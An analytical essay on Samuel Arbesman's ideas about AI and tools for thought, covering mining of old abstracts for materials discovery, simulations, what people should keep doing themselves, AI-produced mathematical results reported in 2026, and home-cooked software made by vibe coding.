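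The predictions also come with a kind of explanation. CsAgGa₂Se₄ never appears with "thermoelectric", but like many good thermoelectrics, it is likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". This is Swanson's pattern, with many weak links in the middle instead of one. A chemist can judge whether the linking words make sense, which was not possible with the unexplained equations that impressed Arbesman in 2013.

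The test has a weakness for Arbesman's purposes. In the historical runs, a prediction counts as a success when scientists go on to study the material as a thermoelectric, so a program scores well if it predicts what researchers will study next. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) reruns the test from the year 2001 on about 100,000 compounds and three properties, using a method that also takes account of which scientists had worked on which materials. On average, its predictions were twice as good as those of the earlier methods, which suggests that these programs are partly predicting scientists' attention. Such a program can still be valuable by bringing a discovery forward by a few years. But Arbesman also hopes for links between fields whose members never meet, and a program scored on predicting what researchers will study would tend to miss those links.

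The technique is also old by the standards of AI. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review, still treats the 2019 study as the defining demonstration that a program can find such unstated links in text. Its main criticism of programs from that period is that they give each word a single position regardless of context, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb have the same position. Newer language models base a word's position on the surrounding passage. That should help most where two fields use the same word for different things, a jargon problem that Arbesman's email list didn't illustrate.

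Arbesman told Thriving on Overload that AI, once aimed at a question, is "merciless in connecting things". But Swanson's successors already had more connections than they could use. The 2019 method is valuable mainly because it ranks those connections and produces a list short enough for a laboratory to test.

### Note-taking apps

Most people who look for a tool for thought find a note-taking app instead. Appleton traces the boom in these apps to late 2019 and early 2020, when Roam Research, an app for linking notes, attracted many users and more than a dozen rivals followed. Arbesman thinks such apps have crowded out other ideas in the field, but he doesn't mind them, because people who write more down have more to search and recombine later. They can also give their notes to an AI model and discuss them with it.

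Arbesman keeps linked notes in a fairly simple app and writes books in Scrivener, a program for long manuscripts. Arbesman planned to spend weeks comparing writing software before starting a first book, but an editor said to use Scrivener and get on with it. Rutt has tried Evernote, Notion, Obsidian and several mind-mapping programs but didn't keep using any of them. Arbesman concludes that the best tool is the one a person uses regularly.

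Matuschak gives a reason to take this rule seriously. Many insights about a tool, he argues, come only when people rely on it for work that matters to them, and nobody will do that with a shoddy one. Still, the rule favours tools that feel comfortable from the start, and Arbesman's own experience includes a counterexample. He told Rutt that learning a functional programming language, in which programs consist of functions applied to other functions, was frustrating at first and required a new way of thinking, but was eye-opening once it made sense. Someone who judged the language by how readily they reached for it in the first week would have given up on a tool that could change how they thought.

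### Models for understanding and models for prediction

Arbesman told Rutt that before computers, a model was usually either a formula, which did nothing by itself, or a physical device such as an orrery, in which turning a crank moves the planets. A computer can run a description of a system, so people can watch what follows from it. Better data and faster machines have made these simulations more detailed, which has greatly improved weather forecasts. But Arbesman thinks the right amount of detail depends on whether the user wants to predict something or to understand it.

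SimCity, a computer game in which the player plans and runs a city, is Arbesman's example of a model for understanding. He doesn't recall the original game having any car parks, so it would be useless for planning parking. But a player who changes one thing and sees trouble appear somewhere else learns that complex systems react in ways their planners didn't intend. A simulation accurate enough to predict traffic on a particular street might have so many parts that the player couldn't tell what caused the trouble.

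Rutt learned a similar lesson at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. Rutt arrived proud of models with 47 adjustable parameters, and the scientists said to come back with three, or preferably one. A modeller with 47 parameters can get almost any result by adjusting them, but then can't tell which part of the model mattered. Rutt added that models of real systems need a fair number of parameters.

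People can also learn the wrong lesson from a simple model. SimCity's players learn the rules its designers wrote, so if those rules exaggerate the effect of taxes, for example, players will become confident in a mistaken view of taxes. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Arbesman acknowledges that a model can oversimplify until it is useless or close to dangerous, and advises people to keep several models without becoming too attached to any of them. This advice works only if people have something to compare the models with, such as a real city's records.

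The 2019 materials program belongs at the predictive end of this range. A chemist in 2009 could have used its 200 numbers for CuGaTe₂ to see that the compound was worth testing, and the linking words to see why it ranked so high. To learn why the compound turns heat into electricity so well, the chemist would still have needed a model of how heat and charge move through the crystal.

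## What people should keep doing themselves: Arbesman's case in 2025 and 2026

A program that picks promising compounds out of old abstracts does some of the work chemists used to do. In the May 2025 interview for Thriving on Overload, Ross Dawson asked Arbesman what role remains for people. Arbesman was reluctant to name any task that only humans would ever be able to do, because people who make such claims turn out wrong, sometimes almost instantly.

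Arbesman compares these claims to the "God of the gaps", a disparaging name in theology for defining God as whatever science can't yet explain. A God defined this way shrinks each time scientists explain something more, and might eventually vanish. People have defined humanity in the same way, as whatever animals, and now AI, can't do. They said only humans used tools, until they noticed other animals using them. They also said AI might recommend things to buy but would never write even bad poetry, which it has since done.

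Arbesman asks what is quintessentially human instead of what is uniquely human, meaning what people want to do themselves whether or not a machine can do it. The answers differ from person to person and might include gardening or time with family. Arbesman counts at least some kinds of thinking among them. This argument does not depend on whether AI really thinks. Arbesman says that it may not, but that it produces at least "a very accurate simulacrum of thought".

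Advances in AI can't refute this position, because it depends on what people value, not on what machines can't do. People still play chess, although programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades. But people play chess for its own sake, whereas they do much of their thinking to get a result. When patients are waiting for a drug and software can find it sooner or more cheaply than chemists can, a company or laboratory has good reason to use the software, and Arbesman offers no reason to leave the work to people who would enjoy it. Machines can also take away one of the rewards of research, because a mathematician can still enjoy working through a problem that a computer has solved but can't be the first to solve it.

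Arbesman objects to outsourcing thought "entirely" but leaves open how much to hand over and which parts. Licklider would gladly have given up plotting graphs. Arbesman thinks society should decide how people want to spend their time and then make sure technology leaves them room for it, but admits to not knowing how to "bend the entire world of big tech toward those ends". Arbesman cites as a precedent the American debate about when children should have smartphones, which Jonathan Haidt did much to start. Parents persuaded by that debate can wait to buy a phone, but chemists whose employer prefers the software don't have a similar choice.

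### Taste and aim

Arbesman told Dawson that, for the near term, people would act almost as managers, using their taste to decide which questions are important or likely to open up new avenues, and then aiming AI at them. He said this was true "right now" but might soon change, much as Licklider had expected his own division of labour to be temporary.

A hard test came about eighteen months later, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to connect a group of towns by cable. Their algorithm always finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses the paper in a blog post, Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Researchers already had an equally fast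 algorithm that made random choices, and one that was almost as fast without them. The improvement will hardly matter to anyone laying cable, but theorists had wanted it for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem.

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (a model called 6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the result carefully, simplified it and clarified it. Licklider had expected people to form the hypotheses as well as judge the results, but here they mostly judged the results. Arbesman had recommended this kind of simplification in 2013 for computer proofs that people can trust but not follow.

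It is harder to say who supplied the aim. Computer scientists had long agreed that this problem was worth solving, so recognizing its importance in 2026 took little taste. Lists of famous open problems reflect the taste of earlier researchers, and AI can work through those problems without anyone adding new ones. Tracing where new and important questions come from would be a better test of Arbesman's claim.

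Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) come closer to that test in *Science at the Frontier*, which analyses more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When these scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked the model what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They still set much of the direction themselves, but they often sought help at the broad, early stage where Arbesman expected human taste to matter most. Asking for suggestions doesn't mean following them, though, and the scientists had all signed up for a special ChatGPT plan. All three researchers also work for OpenAI, one as a contractor.

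Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported more insights from other fields, which is what Arbesman hoped latent spaces would bring. But they said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and that they spent substantial time checking what AI produced. These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study led by researchers at Google, which sells AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

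A backlog makes taste more valuable, because a laboratory that can test only ten of a thousand hypotheses has to choose well. Yet the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed also reported a tilt toward safer questions. Whatever the cause, this tilt works against Arbesman's larger hope. A link between two fields whose members never meet is seldom a safe choice, so people who choose cautiously will leave many such links untested.

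Some AI companies now claim a larger role for their systems than Arbesman's view allows. According to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. Companies present such systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, and that many more people have a share in a discovery, including some who never touched the machine.

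### Pride and loss

Arbesman had hoped that people would feel naches, the pride parents take in their children's achievements, at what machines achieve. Scientists had many chances to feel it in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred mathematical problems. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly certain problems become harder to solve as they get bigger. The headline of AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) sums up how scientists reacted to AI "roiling" their life's work. Vindication is the closest of the three to naches, but it is pride in having been right rather than in the machine's achievement.

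Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects short responses to the October announcement. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and wrote that mathematics would have to change massively as a research discipline. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, could not be further apart. The trick is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers also appear in the solutions.

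This is a better basis for naches than the one Arbesman gave in 2015, which was that people had built the machines. Few mathematicians helped to build OpenAI's models, but Sauer could point to a particular idea that the model had learned and extended, as a parent might recognise a habit in a child. Even so, Sauer used the word "stunned", not "proud". Most people whose work was used to train a model will never be able to trace their contribution.

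Aaronson was both exhilarated and frightened. His blog post ends with *To Life*, the drinking song from *Fiddler on the Roof*, and a prayer that "this terrifying rollercoaster" leads to a world that he and his children will be glad to live in. Arbesman compares the machines to children, whereas Aaronson was worrying about what the machines would mean for real children.

### Choosing technologies deliberately

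Arbesman advises people to decide first what kind of life they want, and then choose technologies that enhance it. He told Thriving on Overload that no single user can make a social media company change its algorithm, but that anyone can refuse to take part. He concedes that this is "easier said than done", because the products have mechanisms that keep people using them against their better judgment. As a rule of thumb, he suggests adopting technologies that spark wonder and delight, while keeping some parts of life free of computers.

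Arbesman's later remarks suggest that delight is an unreliable guide. In a conversation that the investor and writer Jim O'Shaughnessy published as *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People*, Arbesman told him that some of the people most excited by AI were also totally overwhelmed. They were busier than ever and spent all their time using it. Arbesman doubted that this enriched anyone's humanity, yet these people would easily have passed the test of wonder.

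The Resonant Computing Manifesto offers a better test, which is how people feel after using something. Arbesman, who belonged to the group that made it, told O'Shaughnessy that many experiences with computers leave people drained, while "resonant" ones leave them enriched. The group wants to work out how to encourage resonant experiences. AI makes this more pressing because companies can use it to personalise software in very good or very bad ways. Arbesman's examples of good computing include Dynamicland and Folk Computer, both described to Clearer Thinking. Their users move pieces of paper on a table while a camera reads the paper and a projector adds images, so several people can work on something together instead of each looking at a screen.

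Arbesman also wants to change how people learn about computing. The Humanistic Computation Project, a web page he created in January 2025, is a "living syllabus" of books, essays, courses and organisations that treat computing as a liberal art. Its reading list runs from Bush's essay on the Memex to a piece called *Is hand coding becoming obsolete?* Arbesman hopes a community will form around the project and make this approach the default. The project strongly emphasises history, partly because Arbesman finds that earlier enthusiasts had the same worries.

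One example is the People's Computer Company, which was really a newsletter and a centre. Its first newsletter, in 1972, complained that computers were being used against people, to control them instead of freeing them. Arbesman told O'Shaughnessy that the group feels "very much of this moment", and in April 2026 he called it more relevant than ever in his newsletter, *Cabinet of Wonders*. But more than fifty years of similar appeals have not stopped companies from building software that leaves people drained. A syllabus or a manifesto may change what designers and customers want, but Arbesman doesn't explain how either would change what is profitable.

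### Small repairs

Arbesman distrusts plans to remake whole systems. In *Tikkun Olam, One Prompt at a Time*, a 2026 essay in Arc, he and Sara Wolkenfeld, Sefaria's chief learning officer, criticise the utopian promises that surround AI, such as an end to ageing, poverty and ignorance. They prefer what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means looking for the most urgent evils and trying to remove them rather than redesigning society around an ideal. As an example, Arbesman told O’Shaughnessy that people could set up a new kind of school beside the old ones, let them compete, and keep what works.

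Wolkenfeld and Arbesman find the same approach in Jewish sources. "Tikkun olam", or repairing the world, is now a slogan of the Jewish social justice movement, but it originally referred to adjustments that early rabbis made when an established law had bad results in an unforeseen case. The essay compares these adjustments to programmers fixing code. It also cites a saying from *Ethics of the Sages* that people are not obliged to finish the work, but are not free to give it up.

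Wolkenfeld and Arbesman also reject the fantasy of learning everything instantly through a brain-computer interface, saying that this is no way to live as a human being. The rabbis advised students of the Torah to "turn it and turn it again", because a person who rereads a passage after some years finds new meaning in it. The argument is convincing for texts like these, where studying is a large part of the value, but much less so for somebody who just needs to know the safe dose of a drug.

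Piecemeal engineering also takes time, because people have to make a change, watch what happens, and correct it before they make the next one. Mathematicians had no such time when more than a hundred solutions arrived in one announcement, and the essay has no advice for a field that changes faster than its members can adjust. Wolkenfeld and Arbesman write that AI may someday end jobs but won't end work, because creative labour is part of being human. That answers whether people would go on thinking if firms no longer needed them to, but not how they would earn a living.

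### Home-cooked software

Wolkenfeld and Arbesman see AI as most useful when it enables people to make small improvements to their own lives. Their main example is home-cooked software, programs that people make for themselves, their family or their friends. The name comes from the novelist Robin Sloan, who wrote that an app can be a home-cooked meal. Arbesman told Clearer Thinking that when only professionals can write software, it seldom pays to build anything for a handful of users, and that people who can't program learn to ignore the everyday problems a small program would solve. Now they can get that program by describing it to an AI model, a practice known as vibe coding.

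Arbesman's early model for this is HyperCard, which came with Macintosh computers from the late 1980s. As he described it on The Jim Rutt Show, users made "stacks" of cards containing text and pictures and linked them, much like a website on their own machine. They could add a button that made a noise or opened another card, and curious users could make the buttons do more with HyperTalk, a fairly readable programming language. Arbesman learned to program this way and built a simple password generator. Other people built databases, and the first version of *Myst*, the best-selling computer game of the 1990s, was a HyperCard stack.

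Arbesman praises HyperCard for having "low floors and high ceilings", a phrase often credited to the computer scientist Seymour Papert, meaning that beginners could make something at once and experts could make something sophisticated. Spreadsheets are another example, and so was the early web, where people could view the source code of any page, copy it and learn from it. Beginners can't understand the code behind most modern pages.

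AI makes it even easier than HyperCard did for beginners to make software, and people can use it to build very advanced programs. But it may not gradually teach them the skills to move from simple projects to harder ones. HyperCard users who wanted a better button had to learn some HyperTalk, and each thing they learned let them attempt something harder. With AI, they can get the button by asking for it, without learning any code. Rutt told Arbesman that he had written a small project entirely with AI without looking at the code, and that the code might horrify him when he did.

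Arbesman told Clearer Thinking that prompting may be less creative in some ways, since the maker doesn't struggle with an algorithm. But he thinks learning to code is still worthwhile, just as arithmetic is worth learning despite calculators. Programmers get more out of AI tools than other people do, and coding teaches people about language and how computers work. He also points out that coding has always changed. His own generation started with high-level languages and never had to flip switches or write in binary.

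The MIT computer scientist Nir Shavit expects a more drastic change. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), Shavit argues that AI models write readable code only because they learned from human code. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people. Once they trained by playing against themselves, they found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models trained to optimise code to drop human habits of clarity in the same way. Programs would become "algorithmic objects", which people test from the outside as physicists test nature. Nobody would need to read the code to maintain it, because the AI system that wrote it could always analyse or change it.

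This is a forecast, and chess may be a poor guide, because the rules of chess determine whether a program has won. No such rule exists for a family's shopping app, so somebody still has to decide what counts as working. But if Shavit is right, Arbesman's comparison with earlier changes in coding fails. A programmer who writes in a high-level language can't read the binary underneath, but can read the program, which specifies exactly what the computer will do. A prompt is much vaguer, and if the code beneath it were unreadable, people would have no exact statement of the program to study. On The Jim Rutt Show, Arbesman quoted a classic textbook's principle that programs are for people to read and only incidentally for machines to run, whereas Shavit wants computer scientists to plan for programs written for machines rather than people.

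Home-cooked software would remain useful even then. Its makers are also its users, so they can tell whether it does what they wanted, and a mistake in a shopping app seldom does much harm. They would still learn to notice a problem and describe it clearly, which gives them a little practice in taste and aim. But unlike Arbesman with the password generator, they would not learn how the program works, and looking at the code afterwards, as Rutt intended to, would teach them very little.
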